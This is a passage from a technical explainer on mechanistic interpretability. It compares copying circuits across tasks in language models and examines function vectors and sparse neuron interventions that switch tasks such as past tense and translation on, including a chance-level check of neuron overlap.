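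Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits by path patching. They ran the model on two prompts with different answers, moved one head's output from the first run into the second, and let the change reach only one chosen destination, such as the logits or a later head. They started with the heads that affect the logits directly and worked backwards.

Both circuits begin with heads that detect a repeated word ("Robert" in the name task, "pencil" in the colour task) and end with mover heads, which attend to a candidate and raise its logit. Two of these mover heads, head 14 in layer 15 and head 15 in layer 16, do the most to copy the colour and are also among the most important for copying the name. Between these steps, the name circuit has three inhibition heads that steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, and a negative mover head that directly lowers that name's logit. The colour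 circuit instead has three "content gatherer" heads that pass on which object the question is about, which steers the mover heads towards that object's colour.

The two circuits share 25 heads, while four appear only in the name circuit and three only in the colour circuit. The 78 per cent overlap that Merullo and colleagues report is therefore 25/32, the Jaccard index of the two sets.

The researchers also tested whether the shared heads work together in the same way in both tasks. The inhibition heads are active in the colour task too, but they don't help because they spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced these three heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name task. This is better evidence of a common mechanism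 than the count of shared heads, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 Medium has a hidden ability, because the researchers had to supply which colours were wrong.

Other tasks overlapped much less. The circuit for naming a year later than a given year shared 22 per cent of its parts with the colour circuit and 17 per cent with the name circuit. Only 4 of the 16 parts in the circuit for naming a country's capital also served both copying tasks. These comparisons are slightly unfair because Merullo and colleagues traced only attention heads for names and colours, while 9 of the 16 parts in the capitals circuit are MLP blocks. Four of that circuit's seven heads are mover heads from the copying tasks.

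Those four heads attend to "France" and raise the logit of "Paris", which isn't in the prompt. Earlier MLP blocks add information about the country at the position of "France", and the heads carry the answer from there. The same head can therefore copy a name literally in one task and, in another, output something quite different from the word it attends to.

The overlap also shrinks in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on each task and found that the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the heads important to the name task in GPT-2 XL, four mover heads and a negative one, behave the same way in the colour task. A larger model has more heads that can do the same work, so two tasks can use the same method without using the same heads.

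### Copying as part of other string operations

If copying is a step in other tasks, its circuit should be part of theirs. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, looked for this overlap in a model they had trained to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. The model has 58 million parameters, with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Among the operations, "copy" leaves a string unchanged, "echo" repeats its last symbol, "repeat" writes the whole string twice, "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols, "shift" moves the first symbol to the end, and "reverse" puts the symbols in the opposite order.

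The parts here are single numbers in the outputs of the attention and MLP modules, a much finer unit than a head. For each of ten operations, Mondorf and colleagues trained a mask to keep as few of these numbers as possible while changing the model's output as little as possible. They replaced the other numbers with their averages. The copy circuit was the smallest, with 13 per cent of the numbers, and the largest had 39 per cent.

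Mondorf and colleagues conclude that the copy circuit is largely embedded in the other circuits, but their measurements suggest that about half of it is. The amount of overlap also doesn't seem to predict whether a circuit can copy.

| Circuit for | Share of the copy circuit it contains | Accuracy when it has to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 42% | 90% |
| Echo | 56% | 83% |
| Swap | 54% | 65% |
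| Shift | 55% | 16% |
| Reverse | 57% | 0% |

A random set the size of the repeat circuit would contain about 20 per cent of the copy circuit, and random sets the size of the other circuits in the table would contain about 16 per cent. All five overlaps are well above these chance levels. But the circuit that contains the most of the copy circuit, the reverse circuit, cannot copy at all, and the repeat circuit copies best despite containing the least.

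The accuracies are asymmetric. The copy circuit scores zero on echo and repeat and 16 per cent on swap, as we would expect if those operations include copying and add something to it. However, when Mondorf and colleagues tested a circuit on a different operation, they fixed everything outside the circuit at the average values from the circuit's own operation. For the reverse circuit, those values may themselves push the model towards reversing, so its failure on other operations could come partly from what lies outside it.

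In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small a version of the name task in which both names occur twice. This should confuse a circuit that works by rejecting the repeated name, yet the isolated circuit did better than the whole model. The result was an artefact of freezing the rest of the model, which had removed the conflicting information about the other name. An isolated circuit's performance is therefore uncertain evidence about what the circuit does inside the model.

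### Four measures of what a circuit describes

Two tasks may share a part only because every task needs it, though studies such as these tend to treat shared parts as evidence of a shared algorithm. To distinguish the two cases, Li and Subramani (2026) included largely unrelated tasks in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*

The six tasks are two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", indirect object identification, a multiple-choice task called CopyColors, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In CopyColors, a short passage gives the colours of some objects, and the model must pick the colour of one of them from lettered options. The five models are Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction training, and Qwen3 4B.

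Li and Subramani paired each prompt with a corrupted version that has a different answer. They estimated how much each part of the model matters by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two prompts by a gradient, which measures how much a small change in that activation affects the probability of the correct answer. They used two versions of this calculation. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, and RelP (relevance patching) uses modified rules to pass the signal back through the model.

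They carried out the whole analysis with two kinds of part. The coarse parts, which they call components, are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and each model has between 234 and 1,188 of them. The fine parts are single MLP units, and each model has between 229,376 and 350,208 of them. For each of 1,000 prompts, the 10 per cent of parts with the highest scores form that prompt's circuit $C_i$. The task circuit $S$ contains every part that appears in at least half of the prompt circuits.

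Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that the task circuit covers:

$$\mathrm{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

Necessity compares the damage from deleting the task circuit with the damage from deleting a random set $R$ of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Here $\mathrm{acc}(X)$ is the accuracy on 200 new prompts after setting the parts in $X$ to zero:

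$$\mathrm{Necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(R) - \mathrm{acc}(S)}{\mathrm{acc}(\varnothing)}.$$

The specificity gap asks whether a task suffers more from losing its own circuit than from losing those of other tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the number of percentage points that task $A$ loses when the circuit of task $B$ is gone, the gap for $A$, with $k$ tasks in all, is

$$\mathrm{Gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

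The fourth measure is the Jaccard index of two task circuits.

An invented example shows how a task can depend on a stable circuit that is barely specific to it. Suppose the task has three prompts, with circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. The task circuit is {a, b, c}, the parts that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. It contains 3/4, 3/4 and 2/4 of their parts, so reuse is the average, 67 per cent. If accuracy is 90 per cent normally, 80 per cent without three random parts and 35 per cent without a, b and c, necessity is (80 − 35)/90 = 0.5. Suppose a second task has the circuit {a, b, h}. The two task circuits share two parts out of four, so their Jaccard index is 0.5. If deleting a, b and h lowers accuracy on the first task by 50 points, compared with 55 for deleting its own circuit, the first circuit's specificity gap is only 5 points.

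### Components serve every task, and neurons vary from prompt to prompt

Li and Subramani found this pattern in real models when they counted components, but nearly the opposite when they counted neurons. In each cell of the table below, the first number comes from EAP-IG and the second from RelP.

| Unit | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.56 / 0.11 | 0.7 / 5.4 points |
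| MLP neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 0.49 / 0.50 | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

Removing another task's circuit lowers a task's accuracy about as much as removing its own when the circuits are made of components, but far less when they are made of neurons. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gives similar results, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

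Component circuits for different tasks overlap partly because the model has so few MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26, and a prompt circuit found by EAP-IG consists of 24 components, typically including at least 20 MLP blocks. Any two sets of 20 blocks chosen from 26 must have at least 14 in common. RelP's component circuits include more heads and overlap less, but removing them does little more damage than removing random sets, so they are a weak test of specificity.

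In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belong to all six EAP-IG circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head puts about three-quarters of its attention on the beginning-of-text marker, as heads often do when they have nothing to contribute. A second divides its attention between that marker and the prompt. The third, head 18 in layer 15, attends to the material that each task is about: the digits in addition, the truth values in logic and the names in indirect object identification. It is in the addition circuit even though the answer there is normally a number that the prompt doesn't contain, so a comparison of only the two tasks that copy from the prompt might well have led someone to call it a copying head by mistake.

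Li and Subramani tried to exclude such general components by subtracting those that two tasks share, counting only components that appear in every prompt's circuit. For most tasks, removing the remaining components hurt other tasks about as much as their own, or more. Addition was the exception: its exclusive components accounted for 95 per cent of its accuracy but only 25 per cent of the accuracy on other tasks. Absence from one other task's circuit is therefore not enough to show that a component is task-specific. The same caution applies to the copy neurons and task-specific neurons that Ernst and colleagues separate by comparing each task with repetition.

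Some tasks may still share an algorithm. Li and Subramani themselves suggest that some reuse reflects general operations, such as retrieving an item from the prompt, that a model applies in many tasks. The important question is whether related tasks share more than unrelated ones. The two ARC sets clearly do, with Jaccard indices of 0.76 to 0.96 between their component circuits. The 78 per cent overlap in GPT-2 Medium also looks meaningful, because Merullo and colleagues found much less overlap with the other two tasks and could use their knowledge of the name circuit to repair the colour circuit.

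Comparing circuits across tasks makes sense only within one search method, because changing the method changes the circuit more than changing the task does. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP find for the same task have an average Jaccard index of 0.23 for components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks average 0.56.

Neurons avoid the problem of universal sharing, but few of them recur across prompts for the same task. With reuse at about 4 per cent, the task circuit leaves out about 96 per cent of the highest-scoring neurons on a typical prompt. If a neuron has to appear in three-quarters of the prompt circuits instead of half, reuse falls below 2 per cent. Reuse may be low partly because each prompt circuit includes a tenth of all MLP neurons, a very large set in which many neurons probably matter little. But even in smaller circuits, neurons recur much less than components do.

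A search can turn up much the same set each time even when reuse is low. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied the coordinates of the residual stream in seven models. For each of 67 points of English grammar, they took the 1 per cent of coordinates whose size differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When they divided the sentences into halves and searched each half separately, the two sets overlapped by 63 to 95 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for random sets or shuffled labels. Each set summarizes hundreds of sentences, whereas reuse concerns one prompt at a time, so a set of "task neurons" can be highly reproducible and still miss most of what the model uses on a given prompt.

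Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found that the amount of sharing varied. Tests of subject-verb agreement shared 40 per cent of their coordinates with each other on average, but only about 9 per cent with tests of other kinds of grammar. No coordinate was in the top 1 per cent for all 67 points, although one in Gemma was in the top 1 per cent for 52. Tests of irregular word forms, which are probably the closest to changing tense, shared only about 4 per cent with each other. All these tests measure whether a model can tell good sentences from bad ones, so they don't show which parts it uses to produce a past-tense form.

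### Learned features give shorter lists

Many researchers distrust both heads and neurons and use learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is a feature, which ideally corresponds to one concept. If a task used the same few features on every prompt, features would be both stable and specific.

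Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B with an existing set of about 426,000 features. The average specificity gap was 28.3 per cent of the original accuracy for features, 29.7 per cent for neurons and roughly zero for components. Mean reuse was 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons, while component reuse was above 90 per cent on every task. Most of the difference between features and neurons was due to addition. A dictionary four times as large did not improve the results.

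The feature circuits had 226 members on average, compared with 2,242 for the neuron circuits, so they are easier to inspect, but they separate the tasks no better. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and finds that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as the features of sparse autoencoders. So far, there is little reason to train a second network to find features before judging how much tasks overlap.

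### Why two copying tasks share almost no MLP neurons

Indirect object identification and CopyColors share very few MLP neurons, though both should use any neurons that take part in all copying. In Gemma 2 2B, their EAP-IG circuits contain about 1,800 and 6,900 neurons, respectively. The indirect object identification circuit shares an average of 76 neurons with each of the other five circuits. Even if all of that overlap, about 380 neurons, were with CopyColors, the Jaccard index for the two circuits would be below 0.05. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.06 in the other four models.

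This finding is a problem for the simple idea of universal copy neurons, but a smaller one than it seems, partly because Li and Subramani counted only MLP units. The copying mechanisms described so far, from induction heads to mover heads, work through attention, so a search confined to MLP units cannot find them. The copy circuit of Mondorf and colleagues needed almost none of the decoder's MLP activations, but it needed many of the activations in the attention modules that read from the encoder. We can therefore infer little about the attention-output neurons of Ernst and colleagues from the near-absence of shared MLP units.

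The neuron circuit for the name task is also suspect, because deleting it leaves accuracy on that task unchanged. It probably doesn't produce the answer, so its lack of overlap with CopyColors is not very informative.

Li and Subramani found 256 learned features in Gemma 2 2B that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits for the name task. Deleting all of them left accuracy at 100 per cent. But when they deleted each prompt's own top features instead, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

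This difficulty may affect any search for copying that keeps only the units that recur across prompts. What a model copies changes with every prompt, so the search will drop units that represent specific content, such as "Matthew" or "blue". The units that remain must either do something that doesn't depend on the content, such as switching copying on, or respond to the layout of the prompt. A copy neuron that works for any word would have to switch copying on, and researchers need an intervention to distinguish it from a neuron that detects layout.

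CopyColors is also an odd test of copying, because the model answers with the letter of an option rather than a colour. To corrupt a prompt, Li and Subramani reorder the options and leave the passage and question unchanged, so the search favours neurons that respond to the right option's position in the list. A neuron that helps to find "blue" in the passage might behave identically on the original and corrupted prompts, and so score zero. Colored Objects, in which the model has to produce the colour, would have been a closer match for the name task.

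The two tasks may still involve different ways of copying. Feucht and colleagues found separate token and concept induction heads, so a model can have more than one copying route. But the result for MLP neurons has many other possible explanations, so it is only weak evidence against copy neurons in attention outputs. It does mean that a set of neurons found with one copying task may not work for another, so this has to be checked for each task.

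### Does a single neuron have one job?

The case for using small units is stronger if each does something definite. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), an essay that presents itself as a working hypothesis, argues that most neurons are understandable. It estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values as separate poles. Many researchers had believed for years that MLP neurons must mix unrelated concepts, because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. The essay argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for this mixing. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that MLP neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

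Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, came to a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Even so, a model may use many neurons at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many MLP neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to predict text almost as well as they do with all of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of active neurons rises about twentyfold. A short list of clearly labelled neurons can therefore be accurate and still cover only a small part of what the model is doing.

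A neuron with one job can serve more than one task. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" both when the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. It would do the same job in the circuits for two unrelated questions. A neuron that promotes copying could likewise do that one job in the circuits for translation, tense change and repetition. We would learn something about tense change from finding it in a tense circuit only if we also knew that its job there was to copy.

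This work on single jobs covers only MLP neurons, and it may not extend to attention-output coordinates, whose axes the architecture leaves largely arbitrary. Those coordinates are still a sensible place to look for copying that several tasks share, because they lie in the heads that move information and are small enough that two tasks that use the same head differently can be distinguished. But Li and Subramani did not measure how specific these coordinates are, so neither the gap for components nor the gap for neurons can be assumed to hold for them. A study of shared copying in these coordinates needs at least one task that involves no copying, such as addition, to show how much of the shared set appears in every task.

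## Finding the few neurons that switch a task on

Worked examples in a prompt change a model's activations but not its weights, so researchers can try to recreate the useful part of that change on a zero-shot prompt. Ernst and colleagues do this with a small set of attention-output neurons, whereas an earlier method used a whole vector.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. They ran GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on 100 ten-shot prompts per task and averaged each head's output at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. A head scored well if this made the correct answer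 more probable. They averaged the scores over 18 tasks and kept the ten best heads.

The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar{a}_h^{\,t},$$

where $A$ is the set of ten heads. On six tasks, GPT-J answered 5.5 per cent of zero-shot prompts correctly. When the researchers added the matching function vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers, accuracy rose to 57.5 per cent. Llama 2 70B, with 100 heads, improved from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These figures cover only items that the model gets right with ten examples. GPT-J did worse than its average on French translation, at 44.7 per cent, and much worse on the past tense, at 19.7 per cent.

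The vector is the same for every query word, so it cannot contain the answer. Adding it in the last layers has almost no effect, which suggests that it triggers computations in the layers after it. In one test, GPT-J was given the English–French vector and an unfinished sentence about synonyms for "link". It wrote "lien" and then repeated the sentence in French.

Todd and colleagues also tried to separate the choice of a word from what the model does to it. They extracted vectors for repeating the first item of a list, repeating the last item, and giving the capital of the first country. If the two ingredients are separable, simple arithmetic should produce a vector for the capital of the last country:

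$$v_{last\ capital} = v_{first\ capital} + v_{last\ copy} - v_{first\ copy}.$$

For capitals, this vector gave the right answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a function vector extracted from the combined task and 32 per cent for ten examples in the prompt. The same method gave 29 per cent accuracy for putting the last verb of a list in the past tense, compared with 89 per cent for ten examples. For translating the last word into French, it gave 6 per cent, below the 16 per cent of the ordinary function vector.

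A function vector is little help in finding which neurons a task uses. It changes the whole residual stream, and it is built from the same ten heads for every task because Todd and colleagues chose them by their average effect. Other heads may work equally well. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how much their output on task prompts differs from their usual output. For its language task, this method and the older one share only two of their ten heads, but the best vectors built from the two lists score the same.

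### The first selection of neurons

Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI) selects individual neurons separately for each task. The candidates are all the attention-output neurons at the last token: 147,456 in Qwen 3 8B, 86,016 in Llama 3.2 3B and 69,632 in Gemma 3 4B.

The search leaves out MLP units, although the last MLP blocks are responsible for much of the change in a verb's form in the smaller Qwen2 0.5B. If Qwen 3 8B is similar, DSI can find neurons that influence the input to those blocks but not the units that change the verb's form.

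To find the neurons for a task, Ernst and colleagues take 100 zero-shot and 100 10-shot prompts and average each neuron's value over each group. The difference is the amount by which ten examples typically move neuron $i$:

$$\delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\,10\text{-}shot} - \bar{a}_i^{\,0\text{-}shot}.$$

Many of these differences will have nothing to do with the answer. One could find the important ones by adding $\delta_i$ to one neuron at a time and measuring the change in the correct token's logit, but for Qwen this would take nearly 15 million runs of the model (147,456 neurons times 100 prompts). Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced the shortcut behind the gradient-based circuit searches of Li and Subramani: one backward pass through the model gives the gradient of the logit for all neurons at once. The estimated effect is the gradient, averaged over the $N$ zero-shot prompts $x_k$,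 times the difference:

$$\bar{\mathcal{E}}_i = \delta_i \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f(x_k)}{\partial a_i}.$$

Suppose the examples raise a neuron's activation from 0.5 to 2.5 on average, and the logit rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation. The estimated effect is then 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 logits. The $n$ neurons with the largest estimates form the first selection.

These amounts, like a function vector, are the same for every query word, so other parts of the model still have to retrieve the verb. The differences also reflect everything that ten examples change, including the evidence that the answer should be immediate and one word long. So a neuron that promotes short, direct answers could appear in the sets for many tasks.

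### The modified gradient

A plain gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but $\delta_i$ may be large. Ernst and colleagues therefore change how the gradient passes back through the network, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. The model's forward computation stays the same, but the backward pass treats some quantities as constants even though they depend on the input.

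SiLU, an activation function common in MLP blocks, is flat at an input of about −1.28, where its output is −0.28. The plain gradient there is zero, so no signal passes back through the unit, even though raising the input to zero would raise the output by 0.28. The modified gradient instead uses the ratio of output to input, 0.22, which gives the correct change for this case (1.28 × 0.22 = 0.28). For changes that end at an input other than zero, the ratio is only an approximation.

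Multiplication causes a different problem, because the product gets counted twice. If an attention weight of 3 multiplied a value of 4, the product would be 12. (Real weights never exceed 1, but whole numbers are easier to follow.) The gradient is 4 for the weight and 3 for the value, so multiplying each number by its gradient gives 12 twice, or 24 in total. The modified version halves both gradients, so the contributions add up to 12.

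The model also rescales the residual stream before passing it to each layer. Doubling the entire stream therefore doesn't change the layer's input, so the plain gradient gives the stream a total contribution of about zero, even when the answer depends on it completely. Treating the scaling factor as a constant avoids this problem.

Good evidence supports rules of this kind. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared estimated effects with the effects of replacing activations, using 100 pairs of prompts in which two names swap roles. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with plain gradients and 0.956 with the modified ones. However, the biggest gains were for MLP outputs and the residual stream, while DSI searches attention outputs. The rules for attention also differ, since RelP treats the attention weights as constants and DSI halves the gradients.

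Some blind spots probably remain. *AtP* (2024) points out that gradients are misleading when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, because a small change has almost no effect on the head but a large one might shift its attention to another token. DSI's rules don't alter the softmax that produces the attention weights, so the first selection could miss neurons that work by changing where a later head attends.

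### Why the effects don't add up

Even perfect estimates for single neurons wouldn't identify the best set, because neurons interact. Ernst and colleagues illustrate this with the function $f(x) = x^2$, written as a small network. Unit $a_1$ holds $x$ and passes it to units $a_2$ and $a_3$, and the network outputs $a_2 \times a_3$. One intervention adds $\delta_1$ to $a_1$, and another adds $\delta_2$ to $a_2$.

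Let $x = 3$, $\delta_1 = 1$ and $\delta_2 = 2$. Without interventions, the output is 9. Adding 1 to $a_1$ makes both later units 4, so the output is 16. Adding 2 to $a_2$ instead gives an output of 5 × 3 = 15. With both interventions, $a_2$ is 6 and $a_3$ is 4, so the output is 24.

| Intervention | True effect | Estimate from the plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta_1$ alone | 7 | 6 |
| $\delta_2$ alone | 6 | 6 |
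| Both | 15 | 12 |

The two true effects sum to 13, but the joint effect is 15. The extra 2 is the product $\delta_1\delta_2$, which is nonzero only when both interventions are active. The gradient estimate leaves out this product and also the $\delta_1^2 = 1$ from the curvature of the first effect, so it is too low by 3.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give the general form of this error. To leading order it is

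$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output. In the toy network the formula gives exactly 3. They also found that the curvature that matters is mostly a property of the whole network, between 2 and 66 times as large as the curvature of the patched unit's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. One can correct the estimate for a single neuron at modest cost. Correcting for interactions would mean considering every pair, and Qwen has almost 11 billion pairs of candidate neurons.

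DSI avoids that by recomputing the gradient after making some of the changes. In the toy network, once $\delta_2$ is in place, the gradient at $a_1$ is 8 instead of 6. The estimate for the second step is then 8, and the total is 6 + 8 = 14, which includes the interaction and misses only the 1 from curvature.

### Refining the set

The refinement gives every neuron a multiplier $s_i$, so that the intervention adds $s_i\delta_i$. A neuron with a multiplier of 0 stays as it is, and one with a multiplier of 1 moves by the full average difference. The search then looks for

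$$\min_{s} L(s) \quad \text{with at most } n \text{ of the } s_i \text{ different from zero},$$

where $L$ is a loss that measures how badly the model does on the training prompts. The limit $n$ applies only to the number of neurons, not to how far each one moves.

At each step, the optimiser adjusts every multiplier, including those at zero, to reduce the loss, and then sets all but the $n$ largest to zero. For example, if $n = 2$ and the adjustment changes three neurons' multipliers from 1, 1 and 0 to 1.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the third neuron replaces the second. The search therefore finds which neurons to change and how strongly to change them at the same time.

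Ernst and colleagues allow up to 50 such steps and run the search ten times. The first run starts with the neurons from the gradient estimate, each with a multiplier of 1, and the others start with small random multipliers. Random starts can reveal combinations that single estimates miss. For example, if the output is the product of two units that are both zero, both gradients are zero because changing either unit alone has no effect. If both units start slightly above zero, both gradients are positive and the search can increase the two units together.

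The refined sets overlap with the first selections, but a substantial share of their neurons are new. The total size of the changes is sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than before, so larger changes alone do not explain why the refinement works.

### Twelve tasks and one scored token

Ernst and colleagues tested DSI on 12 tasks from the collection that Todd and colleagues assembled. In six of these, the extractive tasks, the model is given three words and must answer with one of them.

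| Extractive task | Abstractive task |
|---|---|
| First of three words | Capitalise a word |
| Middle of three words | Country to capital city |
| The fruit among animals | English word to French |
| The colour among animals | Present tense to past tense |
| The adjective among verbs | Product to company |
| The object among abstract concepts | Sentiment of a short text |

In the abstractive tasks, the model generally has to produce something that isn't in the prompt. Every extractive task involves copying, and a model that repeated one of the three words at random would score about 33 per cent. Capitalising a word is also close to copying. High average accuracy over the 12 tasks therefore partly reflects the model's ability to copy.

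Each prompt has the query after "Q:" and then "A:" on a new line. The researchers use half of each task's items to find the neurons and the other half to test them, so the test words are new. Most tests have 200 prompts, but the past-tense test has 147 and the capitals test has 99. The model is counted as correct if it ranks the first token of the right answer above all other tokens. If a tokenizer splits a past-tense verb into its base form and an ending, repeating the base form would therefore count as correct. This seems to be rare in Qwen, because the model scores only 3 per cent on the past-tense task when neurons make it copy its input.

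The French task has fewer such accidents, because Todd and colleagues removed cognates, words that look alike in the two languages. A pair such as "table → table" would fit both translation and repetition. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) finds that the heads behind function vectors attend more to examples that identify the task unambiguously. Without cognates, nearly every French example fits only translation, so ambiguous examples alone don't explain an overlap with the copy task.

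### What 64 neurons can do

In the October 2026 version of their paper, Ernst and colleagues report that DSI, using less than 0.1 per cent of the candidate neurons, outperforms dense steering vectors, which include function vectors, and often matches a 10-shot prompt. A set of 64 neurons is 0.04 per cent of the candidates in Qwen, 0.07 per cent in Llama and 0.09 per cent in Gemma.

Without an intervention, Qwen got none of the past-tense test verbs right. In the July version, intervening on 16 neurons raised its accuracy to 84 per cent, and intervening on 64 raised it to 92 per cent. The neurons are spread over many heads, mainly in the middle and later layers, and even sets of eight involve several heads. By contrast, the researchers add a function vector at one chosen layer.

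The July version also shows what the two refinements contribute. The figures below are average accuracies over the three models with 64 neurons.

| Method | Abstractive tasks | Extractive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DSI with a plain gradient | 67% | 59% |
| DSI without iterative refinement | 63% | 70% |
| Full DSI | 73% | 98% |

On extractive tasks, both the modified gradient and the refinement matter a great deal in every model. The abstractive results are less clear. In Gemma, the version with a plain gradient scored 77 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the full method.

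Larger sets of neurons helped mostly with extractive tasks. Increasing the set from 16 to 64 neurons raised accuracy on these tasks from 78–92 per cent, depending on the model, to 97–98 per cent. Average accuracy on abstractive tasks hardly changed in Qwen and Llama, and accuracy on some of these tasks fell. Llama translated 2 per cent of English test words into French without an intervention, 80 per cent with 16 neurons and 64 per cent with 32.

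This decline is odd because a search that may use 32 neurons can always use just the best 16, so raising the limit cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. Either the search missed a better solution, its solution worked on the training words but not on new ones, or a lower loss did not mean higher accuracy.

### A new objective in the October version

The loss in the July version had a flaw of the last kind. The search aimed to raise the correct token's logit, regardless of other tokens' logits. Suppose an intervention raises the logit of the correct token, "published", from 10 to 14 and that of "publish" from 11 to 16. By the July measure this is an improvement of 4, although the wrong token's lead has grown from 1 to 2.

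The October version minimises cross-entropy instead, which is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability:

$$L = -\log p(y) = -f_y + \log \sum_{v} e^{f_v}.$$

Here $y$ is the correct token, $f_y$ is its logit, and the sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. If "published" and "publish" were the only tokens, the probability of "published" in the example would fall from 27 to 12 per cent and the loss would rise from 1.3 to 2.1, so the new search would reject the change. Raising every logit by the same amount no longer counts as an improvement, but lowering a competing token's logit does.

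With 64 neurons, average accuracy on abstractive tasks in Qwen and Llama rose from 73–75 per cent in the paper's July version to 87–89 per cent in its October version. Abstractive tasks had more room for improvement because the July version already scored 98 per cent on extractive tasks in these models. The increase is consistent with the idea that the old logit objective limited the search, but comparing two versions of a paper is not a controlled test of one change. Ernst and colleagues' two case studies on copying, which cover tense change in Qwen and translation in Llama, come from the July version and use the old objective.

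Cross-entropy also extends easily to longer answers. In October, Ernst and colleagues steered Gemma 2 towards broad concepts, such as references to legal documents, by averaging the loss over every token of a response. They then intervened at every token position except the first. In July, they had chosen neurons to produce only the first token of an answer, but switched them on at every step of a conversation. That mismatch may help explain why the model kept starting the same sentence when asked about Annie Ernaux.

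## Testing whether the split is real

In their case studies of tense change and translation, Ernst and colleagues split the neurons found for each task into those that they also found for repeating the input and those that they did not. In Qwen 3 8B, 23 of the 32 neurons that switch on the past tense also belong to a set of 2,048 that makes the model repeat its input. In Llama 3.2 3B, 11 of the 16 neurons that switch on English-to-French translation belong to a copying set of the same size. Ernst and colleagues call the shared attention-output neurons in each model the intersection set and the rest, nine in Qwen and five in Llama, the specific set. Calling the intersection set "copy neurons" and the specific set "task-specific neurons" goes further, because these names describe what each part does, and a count of shared neurons can't establish that.

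### Chance is an easy comparison to beat

Random sets would share almost nothing. If a task set has $n$ neurons, the copying set has $m$, and the model has $N$ candidates, the expected overlap is $nm/N$:

$$\text{Qwen: } \frac{32 \times 2{,}048}{147{,}456} \approx 0.44, \qquad \text{Llama: } \frac{16 \times 2{,}048}{86{,}016} \approx 0.38.$$

These numbers follow from the set sizes, and Ernst and colleagues do not report them. The observed overlaps are about 52 and 29 times as large. The probability of sharing at least this many neurons by chance is around 5 in 10³⁶ for Qwen (23 or more) and around 5 in 10¹⁵ for Llama (11 or more).

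The overlap would be too large to be a coincidence if a search were equally likely to pick any neuron, but Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI) favours neurons that change when worked examples precede the query and that can move the logits. If only a limited pool of neurons meets these conditions, whatever the task, the overlap could arise without any special connection between tense and copying. In Qwen, two random sets from a pool of about 2,850 neurons, or 1.9 per cent of the candidates, would share 23 on average. In Llama, a pool of about 2,980 neurons, or 3.5 per cent, would be enough to explain the overlap of 11.

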